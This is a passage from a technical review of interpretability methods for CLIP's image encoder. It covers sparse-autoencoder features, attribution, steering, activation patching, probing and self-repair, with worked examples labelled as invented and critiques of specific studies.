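A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Whether the horizon feature fires then depends on its competitors as well. If the 64th-highest value is 0.35, a feature at 0.40 survives. Put a parasol and a sailing boat into the scene, and several other features may rise above 0.40 and push it out, even if its own pre-activation hasn't changed. One can still explain a close call by comparing the feature with the best competitor r that missed the cut, since the difference

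uⱼ − uᵣ = (wⱼ − wᵣ) · v + bⱼ − bᵣ

splits into the same terms. A variant called BatchTopK makes the cut across a whole batch of inputs, so whether a feature fires can even depend on the other images in the batch.

Nobody seems to have applied this full split to CLIP's final embedding. The algebra is simple and the contribution terms have been tested with texts, but we don't know how few heads would account for a typical feature. The closest precedent is in language models. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the combined head outputs of single attention layers in GPT-2 Small and other models. They split each feature's pre-activation by head and then, with the attention weights held fixed, by source token, which they call direct feature attribution.

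They also extended it backwards through earlier attention layers, but it can't pass through the MLPs because they are not linear. This would be a serious gap in CLIP, where neurons in the middle layers compute much of what late heads pass on. They also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so a head's name can usually explain only part of what it does.

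### What a feature does to a text score

A feature can activate strongly without making CLIP more likely to predict "dog". *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) measures how features affect the output. It trains top-k autoencoders with 30,000 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the class token after the last block of several CLIP models. The class token is still a plain sum at this point, so splitting a pre-activation would work without holding any normalisation fixed.

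One way to link a feature to a word is to apply the logit lens to its decoder vector. With gⱼ = P · LN(dⱼ), the lens score is

Lensⱼ(t) = cos(gⱼ, t)

This number is the same for every photograph, including those on which the feature is off. Dreyer and colleagues contrast it with an attribution computed for each image. With y for the image's cosine similarity to the text, they multiply the activation by the gradient:

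Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

This estimates how much y would fall if one set the feature to zero. Their derivation, which neglects the learned offset β in the final normalisation, gives

Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · κⱼ · (Lensⱼ(t) − y · cos(gⱼ, v))

where κⱼ is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The attribution thus contains the lens score, but differs from it in two ways. It scales with how strongly the feature fires, and it subtracts a correction. The correction is there because cosine similarity ignores length. If a feature points in nearly the same direction as the whole embedding, more of it mostly lengthens the embedding and hardly turns it towards the text.

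Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose our photograph scores y = 0.26 for "dog".

| Feature | Lens score | Cosine with the embedding | aⱼ · κⱼ | Lens score × aⱼκⱼ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet fur | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 | +0.014 |
| Animal outdoors | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.060 | −0.010 |
| Poodle | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The lens ranks "poodle" first, although there is no poodle in the picture. Multiplying each feature's score by its activation removes "poodle" but ranks "animal outdoors" first. The attribution for "animal outdoors" is negative, because adding more of that feature would turn the embedding away from "dog" and towards outdoor animals in general.

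To test which ranking is more faithful, Dreyer and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero one after another and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. They also started with every feature at zero and restored them in order. The gradient attribution did well in both tests, and the plain lens score did worse. Multiplying the lens score by the activation made it perform about as well as the gradient when deleting features, but often still worse when restoring them. So most of the lens's weakness in the deletion test came from ignoring the activation, and the gradient's remaining advantage was greater when few features were present.

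The plain lens score did best in one comparison, where Dreyer and colleagues ranked features by their average attribution over 500 random images instead of images of the class. Every method that depends on reference images got much worse, which makes sense because most random images contain nothing relevant to the class. The lens is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist features for a word, and the gradient is better for explaining one photograph. Neither identifies the heads or patches that made the feature fire.

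### Unexpected cues

Because the attribution doesn't require a name for the feature, it can turn up cues that nobody thought to look for. In a ViT-B/16, Dreyer and colleagues first recorded how much each feature usually contributes to a class's score on images of that class. They then looked at images of other things that nevertheless scored high for the class, and flagged features that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual. After checking the flagged features by hand, they had 232 cases:

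| Kind of cue | Cases | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | 76 | "crane" as a bird or a machine |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Writing in the image | 21 | CLIP responds to letters or words in the picture |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | a cue that tends to accompany the class |

Two-thirds of these cases involve compound nouns or words with several meanings, where the problem is at least partly in the text. Longer class descriptions helped with both, but made no difference to the spurious correlations. Starting the search from the feature avoids the ambiguity of a word, but naming the feature from its images can be difficult.

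For each feature, Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate it most look to one another. Most features scored low, but strongly activating features tended to score higher. Some high-scoring features, such as those for clip art and game renderings, matched none of the roughly 21,000 category names the researchers tried.

Their best evidence that such a cue matters comes from a version of CLIP for skin images. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognise melanoma, and two of the most influential features encoded red or pink tints. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Because they changed the pixels and saw the predicted shift in the answers, this is much stronger support than a high attribution alone. They then retrained the classifier with random changes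 along the red direction, and the drop in melanoma accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 5.

### Autoencoders at several layers

All of these features are at the end of the encoder. To find where a feature forms, one can train an autoencoder at each layer and look for the first layer with a matching feature. If a "dog" feature appears at layer 9 but not at layer 8, layer 9 may have created it, but this comparison alone doesn't prove it.

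This is weak evidence, because each autoencoder learns its own dictionary, and a feature gets an entry only if it helps reconstruct the training states within the allowed number of active features. Layer 8 may contain information about the dog even if its dictionary has no dog feature. The information may be too faint to get an entry, divided among entries for "spaniel", "terrier" and "snout", or located in the patch tokens when the autoencoder takes only the class token as input.

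Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an autoencoder on the class token at each of the 40 layers of the image encoder DINOv2. They counted 209 active features at layer 24, 80 at layer 28, 917 at layer 32 and 9,484 at layer 36. The count probably fell between layers 24 and 28 because the autoencoder at layer 28 found fewer useful directions, not because DINOv2 discarded more than half its concepts.

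CLIP's autoencoders also vary between layers. *Prisma* (2025), a paper on an interpretability toolkit, reports that only 45% of the autoencoder features at layer 1 of a ViT-B/32 ever fired, compared with 98% at layer 2. If a feature seems to be missing at layer 1, CLIP may still represent it there, but the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

The most detailed study of this kind on CLIP is *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025). They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer of a ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. Each autoencoder represents a state of 768 numbers using a dictionary of 49,152 features. Some use top-k to limit the number of active features, while others penalize activations.

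Typically, 300 to 700 features fired on a patch token, compared with 20 to 50 on a GPT-2 token. More features fired on patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject, and this pattern lasted to the final layer. Few features fired on the class token in the early layers, then many began to fire around layers 6 and 7. This is consistent with the token starting with no information about the image and gathering it through the layers.

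The absolute numbers mean less than they seem to, because they depend heavily on the penalty. For autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, Joseph and colleagues report these average numbers of active features:

| Layer | All tokens, strong penalty | Class token, strong penalty | All tokens, weak penalty | Class token, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3 | 598 | 36 |
| 1 | 250 | 4 | 1,479 | 89 |
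| 3 | 417 | 7 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

The class token activates more features in deeper layers under both penalties, so that trend looks real. But at layer 5, making the penalty ten times weaker raises the number of active features from 31 to 1,285. That is more than the state has dimensions, so the description is hardly sparse. Comparing layers makes sense only if their autoencoders have similar sparsity and reconstruct their states about equally well.

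A better test of when the information first appears is to train a linear classifier to predict the later feature's activations from earlier states. If the classifier succeeds at layer 5, the feature is decodable there, even if the layer-5 dictionary has no matching feature. The encoder may still not use the information at that layer.

### Matching features between layers

Each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 812 at one layer does not correspond to feature 812 at the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches features across layers by their decoder vectors. The method first multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's threshold, because internal states grow with depth and the thresholds reflect this growth. It then pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one at the other to minimize the total squared distance between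 paired vectors.

The method pairs every feature, so even a new feature gets a partner, and the distance between the two has to show that the match is bad. Balagansky and colleagues found that distant pairs tended to have different meanings. They tested the method on the language model Gemma 2, using another language model to compare descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, and the number rose only after about layer 10. Their main explanation is that the early autoencoders differ in sparsity, so the failure may be due more to the autoencoders than to Gemma. They can also chain matches from layer to layer, but they expect errors to build up over more layers.

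*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains transcoders, which are sparse replacements for the MLPs, and multiplies the decoder vectors of one layer by the encoder vectors of a later one. A high product means that the earlier feature's output would help activate the later feature. This makes the product better suited to tracing causes than the similarity between two decoder vectors. The paper also cites evidence that most features in the residual stream change little from layer to layer.

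The first layers are an exception. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 86.8% of GPT-2's layer-0 features had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Between later layers, 60% to 70% of features persisted. The threshold is lenient, so a feature that persisted may still have changed a lot. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 9% of its squared length.

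None of these matching experiments used CLIP. For CLIP, it would be wise to check any match on images as well, by testing whether the two features fire on the same patches of the same photographs, because a shared decoder direction isn't enough. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which concerns language models, points out that a feature can change where the next layer's heads attend without resembling any recognisable word. The same could happen in CLIP, where a feature might make a late head attend to the dog's patches without itself pointing towards "dog".

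Features don't need to be matched across layers if one model learns the features of all layers together. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained such models, called cross-layer transcoders, on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. A cross-layer transcoder computes sparse features from the input to each MLP and uses them to reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. A feature computed at layer 3 can therefore help reconstruct the MLP output at layer 10, so the model doesn't need to learn it again there.

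Each MLP's output came mostly from features of the same layer for patch tokens, but from many layers for the class token. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 source layers recovered the original accuracy. The reconstructions were good on average, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, but they were worst around layers 7 to 9, which makes features that form there harder to locate. The transcoder also models only the MLPs, not the attention that moves information between tokens, so it can't show which patch the information about the dog came from.

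### Where a feature fires and what drives it

An autoencoder trained on patch tokens gives each feature a map of the patches where it fires. In the later layers, those patches can be far from the image evidence that made the feature fire, because attention has thoroughly mixed information across patches.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained an autoencoder at every layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They traced single activations back to the input patches with AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network and accounts for attention. One feature, which they call "despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. They traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and found that the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

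To test the method, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance. The patches that AttnLRP ranked highest restored the feature's activation much faster than the patches on which the feature fired most strongly. Tracing helped a little even for features that fire in the right place.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand and counted those that fired away from their evidence. Few did before layer 9, and those fired only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22. The counts rest on a small sample and personal judgment, but they suggest that most firing maps are roughly right and that those from late layers need more care.

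Another check takes less work and needs only a second crop of the photograph. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) shift the crop by one patch horizontally and vertically, so that most patches keep the same pixels but get new positions and slightly different surroundings. They then measure how far a feature's activation moves between matching patches. Features that respond to local detail stay on the same content, while features that carry information about the whole image can jump elsewhere. If our horizon feature fires on the skyline in one crop and on a random patch of sand in the other, we can learn little from where it fires.

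### Steering from different layers

Joseph and colleagues also measured how turning up a feature changes CLIP's output. They set the feature to a fixed strength on all patches, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in CLIP's probabilities over a list of 5,000 words. Their steerability score averages the squared changes over images and sums them over words. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto n words, the score is about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words or fewer.

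At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they sampled passed this threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". They put the typical share in the deeper layers at 10% to 15%. A similar share of the residual stream's coordinates passed. In a sample of a quarter of each, some 12,000 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while fewer than 200 coordinates reached about 50. Much of the features' wider coverage therefore comes from their greater number.

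A feature can have a clear meaning and still score low. One feature raised "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "shell" together, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that the right word for it was missing from the list. They used a strength of 150 because larger values had no further effect, so a high score shows what a feature can do when forced, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary photograph.

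The abstract's claim that the middle layers worked best refers to a different experiment, in which Joseph and colleagues suppressed features to remove a misleading cue. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they suppressed features for blond hair to improve gender classification. On Waterbirds, they suppressed features for land or water backgrounds. In the strict setting, they aimed to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy, while in the relaxed one they allowed small losses in the other groups.

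| Task and setting | Intact worst group | Best result | Best layer | Result at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% | 7 and 8 | 80.56% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% | 9 | 83.33% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% | 2 | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.6% | 5 | 23.83% |

The best layer ranges from 2 to 9, so "middle" is a loose description. In the strict CelebA test, layers 7 and 8 probably beat layer 11 by only one image, since all the worst-group percentages for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, which suggests the group has 180 images. The relaxed Waterbirds result is more convincing because layers 3, 5 and 6 all passed 33%, while layer 11 hardly improved.

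Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate early, before the encoder mixes them with other information, and local ones such as hair colour later. Two tasks are too few to establish this rule, and their third doesn't help because they tried it only at the last layer. In that task, suppressing 495 features for writing made CLIP harder to fool with words added to a photograph, raising accuracy on one benchmark from 54% to 79%.

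## Testing whether the model uses what was found

Joseph and colleagues suppressed background features in CLIP and worst-group accuracy rose, which showed that CLIP had been using those features. Lens readouts and contribution maps don't test whether CLIP uses a feature. They describe CLIP's internal state, but CLIP might give the same answer if that state were different.

A feature can be decodable without affecting the model's output. All the information about a dog in an image is already in the pixels, so a flexible enough classifier could detect it there, before CLIP has computed anything. Deeper in the encoder, a patch token may contain "dog" without any later attention head using it.

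Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the gap in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's internal states, could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the probe relied on had almost no effect on the transformers' accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

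However, further interventions suggested that the apparently unused directions help determine which bracket the model attends to. So even a clear negative result from one ablation doesn't prove that a feature is unused.

### Copying a state from one image to another

Activation patching tests for use by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs, which carries over to CLIP's image encoder as follows:

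1. Take the photograph of the dog on the beach and make an edited copy in which a cat of the same size replaces the dog.
2. Run the original through the encoder and save all the internal states. This is the clean run.
3. Run the edited copy and record its scores. This is the corrupted run.
4. Run the edited copy again, but replace the state at one site with the saved state from the original. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
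5. Measure how far the score moves towards the original's.
6. Repeat for other sites and other pairs of images.

A site can be a token after some layer, a group of tokens, or the output of one head. For the score, it is best to use the difference between the two texts that the edit is meant to separate:

D = cos(v, t_dog) − cos(v, t_cat)

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

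A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the original difference. Recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1. For language models, Zhang and Nanda recommend using the equivalent difference rather than the probability of the right answer, partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. In CLIP, probabilities also depend on which texts the user lists.

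The following numbers are invented. The original photograph has D = 0.077 and the edited one has D = −0.063.

| State copied from the dog run into the cat run | Patched D | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on the animal, before layer 1 | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Patches on the animal, after layer 12 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Patches on the animal, after layer 22 | −0.049 | 0.10 |
| Class token, after layer 12 | −0.056 | 0.05 |
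| Class token, after layer 22 | 0.056 | 0.85 |
| Output of head A in layer 21 to the class token | −0.028 | 0.25 |

The first row has to be 1 if the edit changed only those patches, because copying them turns the edited image back into the original. The later rows show the information moving out of the animal's patches and into the class token somewhere between layers 12 and 22. The recoveries don't add up to 1, and they don't have to, because the same information passes through several of these sites in turn.

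Running the test in both directions gives more information. Copying from the dog run into the cat run tests whether a site is enough to bring back "dog", while copying from the cat run into the dog run tests whether the site is necessary to keep it. If two heads each supply enough of "dog" for CLIP to choose that label, neither head is necessary.

Patching a whole token also copies everything else in it, such as fur colour and lighting. To test a single feature, one can copy only the component along its direction. With u for that direction, scaled to length 1, the patched state is

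z_patched = z_cat + (u · (z_dog − z_cat)) u

If the whole token gives a recovery of 0.70 and the feature's direction gives 0.05, the token matters, but the feature explains little of its effect. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) estimated a direction from some pairs of images and used it to shift vision-language models' answers on a held-out pair.

### Choosing the pair and the controls

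CLIP has to tell the two images apart. If it still scores the edited photograph as a dog, D_clean − D_corrupted is close to zero and the recovery is meaningless. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored photographs for questions about left and right, and keeps only the pairs that the model answers correctly both ways. This filter is a good rule, but mirrored images are awkward for patching CLIP because nearly every patch changes. Two separate photographs have the same problem, since patch 100 may show a snout in one and grass in the other. An edit that keeps the rest of the scene fixed allows patches to be compared one by one.

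Several controls are cheap:

- Copy a state into the run it came from. The output should stay exactly the same.
- Copy all 257 tokens after the same layer. Recovery should be exactly 1.
- Copy the state from an unrelated photograph without a dog. If this also gives a high recovery, disturbing the site may be enough to shift the score.
- Copy an equal number of patches from elsewhere in the image.
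- Score a contrast that the edit shouldn't affect, such as "beach" minus "desert".

The result also depends on how many positions are patched at once. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched activations in vision-language models between pictures of a blue banana and a yellow one. Patching only the last position, as is usual in language models, did not work because the visual information was spread over many image tokens. Patching all the image tokens captured most of the effect. Similarly, testing CLIP's image patches one at a time could show no effect even if the dog's patches matter as a group.

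ViT-L/14 has 24 layers and 257 tokens, so testing every token after every layer takes 6,168 patched runs for each pair. It is quicker to start with groups of patches and divide only the groups that have an effect.

### Noise, blur and matched edits

The edited cat is one of several ways to make the corrupted run. Another common way is to add random Gaussian noise. For example, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Adding noise doesn't require a second image, but the model may never have seen anything like it in training.

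Zhang and Nanda found that the choice between adding noise and replacing the subject can change the result. When they looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model, recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, produced a much weaker peak. The two methods also identified different attention heads on another task. Under noise, one early head seemed to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. This head normally detects a repeated name, but it largely stopped doing so when noise distorted the name.

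They call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms. They recommend replacements that look like normal inputs, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the replacements gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with images in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. They paired photographs that differed in one respect, such as a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, and tested two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA. When they patched the MLPs, only the last layers appeared important with noise, whereas the middle layers appeared important with the image pairs. They consider the image-pair result more reliable, partly because earlier studies also found middle layers important. This is weak support because the earlier studies might share the same bias. The stronger argument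 is that the paired images are ordinary photographs, unlike the noisy ones.

Golovanevsky and colleagues' test with edited images can be used on CLIP, although the layers they identified don't carry over because they patched the models' text processing. They used an image generator to replace one part of a photograph, for example swapping the sand under a sitting man for a chair, and got results much like those from their real pairs. The generator sometimes added artefacts, such as extra fingers on a hand. In a CLIP experiment, such an artefact could make a patch look important for "dog" when the effect comes only from a badly drawn paw. *V-SEAM* (2025) extends the idea to separate edits of objects, attributes and relations.

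Blurring falls in between. A blurred dog is still a brown shape on a pale background, so much of the evidence for "dog on a beach" remains. Patching then finds sites that restore fine detail, such as fur texture, and may miss those that carry shape or colour. Blurring the whole photograph also removes detail from the sea and the sand, so a high recovery may have nothing to do with the dog.

### A transformer that counts

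In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) patched the internal states of a vision transformer and trained probes on the same states. Their results show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. They used a 12-layer ViT-B/32 classifier rather than CLIP, fine-tuned to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. Every shape filled whole image patches, so patching the states could add or remove a shape without cutting it in half.

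In the basic experiment, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the square. Huang and Chang copied states between the two and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

| State copied | Layers where the answer follows the copied state |
|---|---|
| The rectangle's patches, or the same patches left empty | early |
| The square's patches | middle |
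| The class token | last |

The first row is what one would expect. Copying the rectangle's patches in an early layer amounts to drawing the rectangle.

The second is stranger. The square is in both images, so copying it should not affect the count. But in the middle layers, copying the square from the two-object image made the model answer 2, and copying it from the one-object image made the model answer 1. The square's patches had evidently acquired some information about the number of objects elsewhere in the image.

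Linear probes could barely decode the count from object patches in those layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% only in the last layers, where patching the objects no longer changed the answer. Probes on the class token passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching that token had no effect until the end of the network.

Searching with a probe would therefore have picked the object patches at the depth where the model had stopped using them, and placed the count in the class token several layers too early.

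The middle-layer patches held only part of the information. When the original image had three objects and the other had only the rectangle left, copying the rectangle's patches raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Copying a square's patches as well didn't help. Huang and Chang report that the general pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

The probes may have been weak partly because the dataset was small. It had 1,000 images, 750 of them for training, and each token has 768 numbers, so a probe could miss a faint signal. Dataset size can't be the full explanation, because the same amount of data was enough for the class token. A linear probe on one token would also miss a count spread over several tokens or stored in a non-linear form.

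The class token's late effect also does not prove that the model doesn't use the token's earlier content. If a class token containing "two" is copied into the one-object run at layer 6, later heads still read "one" from the patches and write it into the class token, where it can outweigh the copied count. The copied information was then redundant or overwritten, and the same may happen to the information behind an early "dog" readout in CLIP.

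### Shuffling the class tokens

The lab note *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, published in January 2026, tests a similar idea on ordinary photographs. It takes batches of 128 images, swaps class tokens between the images at one layer, and then runs the remaining layers. Because every token comes from a real photograph, the change is less artificial than noise.

In all five vision transformers the note covers, probes could read the correct ImageNet class from the class token more accurately with each layer. Yet exchanging class tokens in early layers left the models' accuracy unchanged. Accuracy fell only when the tokens were exchanged in the last layers, and in the CLIP model it hardly fell even then. The author suggests that these networks mainly prepare informative patch tokens, which the last layers can use to produce an answer starting from almost any class token.

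The setup explains why the CLIP result looks like the most extreme case. The note used a version of CLIP ViT-B/32 that averages the patch tokens and feeds the average to a classifier trained for the experiment. Exchanging class tokens at the end therefore could not affect the answer, whatever they contained. CLIP's own readout, by contrast, uses only the class token.

Patch tokens can attend to the class token, so an early exchange could have spoiled them too. Accuracy hardly changed, so this classifier probably relies little on information that the patches take from the class token. However, the classifier performed quite poorly, and a probe on the final class token did better.

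One could test CLIP's own readout by exchanging the class tokens after each layer and scoring the final class token against the usual text vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues found that most of the useful direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers, which suggests that early exchanges would do little harm. But this doesn't rule out a larger effect, because an early class token can also influence what later heads attend to.

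### Do the patches that matter lie on the object?

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied patching to individual image tokens in CLIP and compared the results with the position of the object named in the text. They corrupted the photograph with Gaussian noise, restored one token at one layer from the clean run, and computed

Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

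where s is the similarity between the image and a single text. They then measured how far each token's patch overlapped with a hand-drawn box around the target, using the ratio of shared to total area (intersection over union, or IoU).

Across 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and IoU was 0.062. It was low at every layer, though it rose slightly towards the last layers. In one example, for the text "the lady with the blue shirt", a token with Γ = 0.718 had an IoU of 0.049, and several other high-ranking tokens didn't overlap with the box. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the tokens that matter most to CLIP's score often lie outside the target.

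The overlap measure makes it hard to tell whether this result counts against using patching to find the dog. A patch is much smaller than most objects, so even a patch entirely inside an object's box has a low IoU. If the box covers 20 patches, the IoU is 1/20, or 0.05. The token with an IoU of 0.049 could therefore be entirely inside the lady's box. The share of the patch's area that lies inside the box would have been a clearer measure.

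Pooling the images would cause another problem, because a patch's score depends on the size of its box. A patch inside a box of four patches scores 0.25, while a patch inside a box of 100 scores 0.01, even if both lie fully on their targets. The paper doesn't explain how the samples were combined.

A low correlation is also partly to be expected when few tokens matter. If a dog covers 20 of 256 patches, and the only two patches with any effect are both on the dog, the correlation between a patch's effect and whether it is on the dog is only about 0.30. The observed correlation of 0.062 is well below that, so having few tokens that matter can explain only part of the result.

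Noise damages the whole photograph, and Γ uses one text instead of a contrast between two. A token might therefore raise the score for "the lady with the blue shirt" because it restores a woman, the colour blue, or just the impression of a normal photograph. To tell these apart, we would need to measure the token's effect on unrelated texts. If it raises the score for "a photo of a car" by the same amount, the token carries nothing specific to the lady.

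Kumar S and colleagues also tested blur and a corruption method based on diffusion models, but on larger vision-language models. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, which suggests that Gaussian noise isn't the only cause of the low correlation. These experiments still have the same problem with IoU, and they don't show how CLIP would respond to a matched edit.

Background patches that store information about the whole image could produce the same pattern. Nagini, Akhil and colleagues (2026) report in *Outlier Tokens Drive Attention Patterns in Vision Transformers* that such tokens also lose local detail. Restoring the token for a patch of wall could recover much of the information about the lady.

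If global storage were the main explanation, the correlation should be high in the first layers, before attention has moved much information around, and then fall. Kumar S and colleagues found that it was low from the start. However, a single clean patch among hundreds of noisy ones may have so little effect in an early layer that random variation hides any pattern. The layer-by-layer result is therefore only weak evidence against global storage.

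Finally, CLIP may actually use the surroundings. Its training doesn't require it to match "the lady with the blue shirt" to one person in a crowd, so it can draw on other women and other blue things.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* reports a contrasting result. It changed one region of an image and patched the tokens over that region in three vision-language models. Patching these tokens had a substantial effect in the earlier layers, but the effect faded before the final token became the main influence. Those layers belong to the language model, so this finding doesn't contradict the CLIP result, but it suggests repeating the CLIP experiment with matched edits, a contrast between two texts, and groups of patches.

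### Patching heads in classifiers and contrastive encoders

In the post that introduced the emoji lens, Joseph changed an image classifier's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching one head, head 4 in layer 11. She patched only the head's output to the class token. According to the post, the head gathers information about the cat's ears and face from the image patches.

This is direct evidence that the head affected that decision. But if "tabby cat" led "Border collie" only slightly, a small effect would have been enough to change the label, so the size of the lead before and after patching would be more informative. Joseph lists as open problems whether the head does the same on other images of cats and dogs and what the rest of the circuit looks like. The model was not CLIP, so one can't find the corresponding head in CLIP by looking up head 4.

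Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, did patch CLIP, again a ViT-B/32. The paper studies models that agree with false statements about a picture, such as that a couch is above a teddy bear when it isn't. CLIP made this mistake far less often than LLaVA. Patching single heads in CLIP had little effect, but patching the pooled output or the projection into the joint space raised cosine similarity with the correct text by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average. In one example, a question about colour, it rose from 0.18 to 0.25. Patching in states from matching examples had a larger effect than patching in states from random ones. As a further control, Thube copied a run's own states back into it.

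Thube concludes that CLIP's decision forms late, around the projection. The experiment can't establish this, because everything in an image embedding passes through the projection, so replacing the projection's output replaces the whole answer, wherever the encoder computed it.

It is also unclear which encoder the experiment patched. The paper describes the clean and corrupted runs as the same image with two different statements. CLIP's image encoder never receives the statement, so its states would be identical in both runs and copying them would change nothing. If the patches went into the text encoder, the shifts are not evidence of where CLIP detects a visual feature. The controls can't settle which encoder was patched, because a patch in either one could pass them.

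### When later layers make up for a loss

Removing a head may hardly change the "dog" score even if the head directly contributes most of it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of discrepancy was common in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper compared each layer's direct contribution to the model's answer with how much the answer's score fell when the layer's output was replaced with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures were largely unrelated except in the late layers.

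To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer and recomputed the direct contributions of all the others. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and some later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and might be expected to make it robust to losing them.

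For a head that directly contributes d to the dog-minus-cat difference D, the change after removing it is

change in D = −d + Σ (d′ₘ − dₘ)

where dₘ and d′ₘ are the direct contributions of every later component m before and after the removal. Here are some invented values, leaving aside changes in the final normalisation:

| Component | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 21 | 0.040 | 0.000 | −0.040 |
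| Head C, layer 23 | 0.010 | 0.028 | +0.018 |
| MLP, layer 23 | −0.012 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| Total | 0.038 | 0.022 | −0.016 |

Ablation alone would reduce head A's contribution from 0.040 to 0.016. The difference is worth reporting because it distinguishes self-repair from redundancy. In self-repair, the other heads' contributions change in response to the ablation, whereas in redundancy those heads were already writing enough "dog" for CLIP to keep the label, and their contributions stay the same.

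The final layer normalisation can add to the effect, since it usually scales up the remaining components when a large one disappears.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual heads across ordinary text and found that self-repair is noisy, rarely complete, and varies widely between heads. The paper attributes part of the effect to a small number of neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, and that have less to erase when those components are removed.

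In CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap between the neurons' indirect and second-order effects in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 to self-repair. But their experiment doesn't distinguish between later layers responding to the removal and the neurons being redundant. Recomputing the later layers' contributions after each removal, as McGrath and colleagues did, would distinguish the two.

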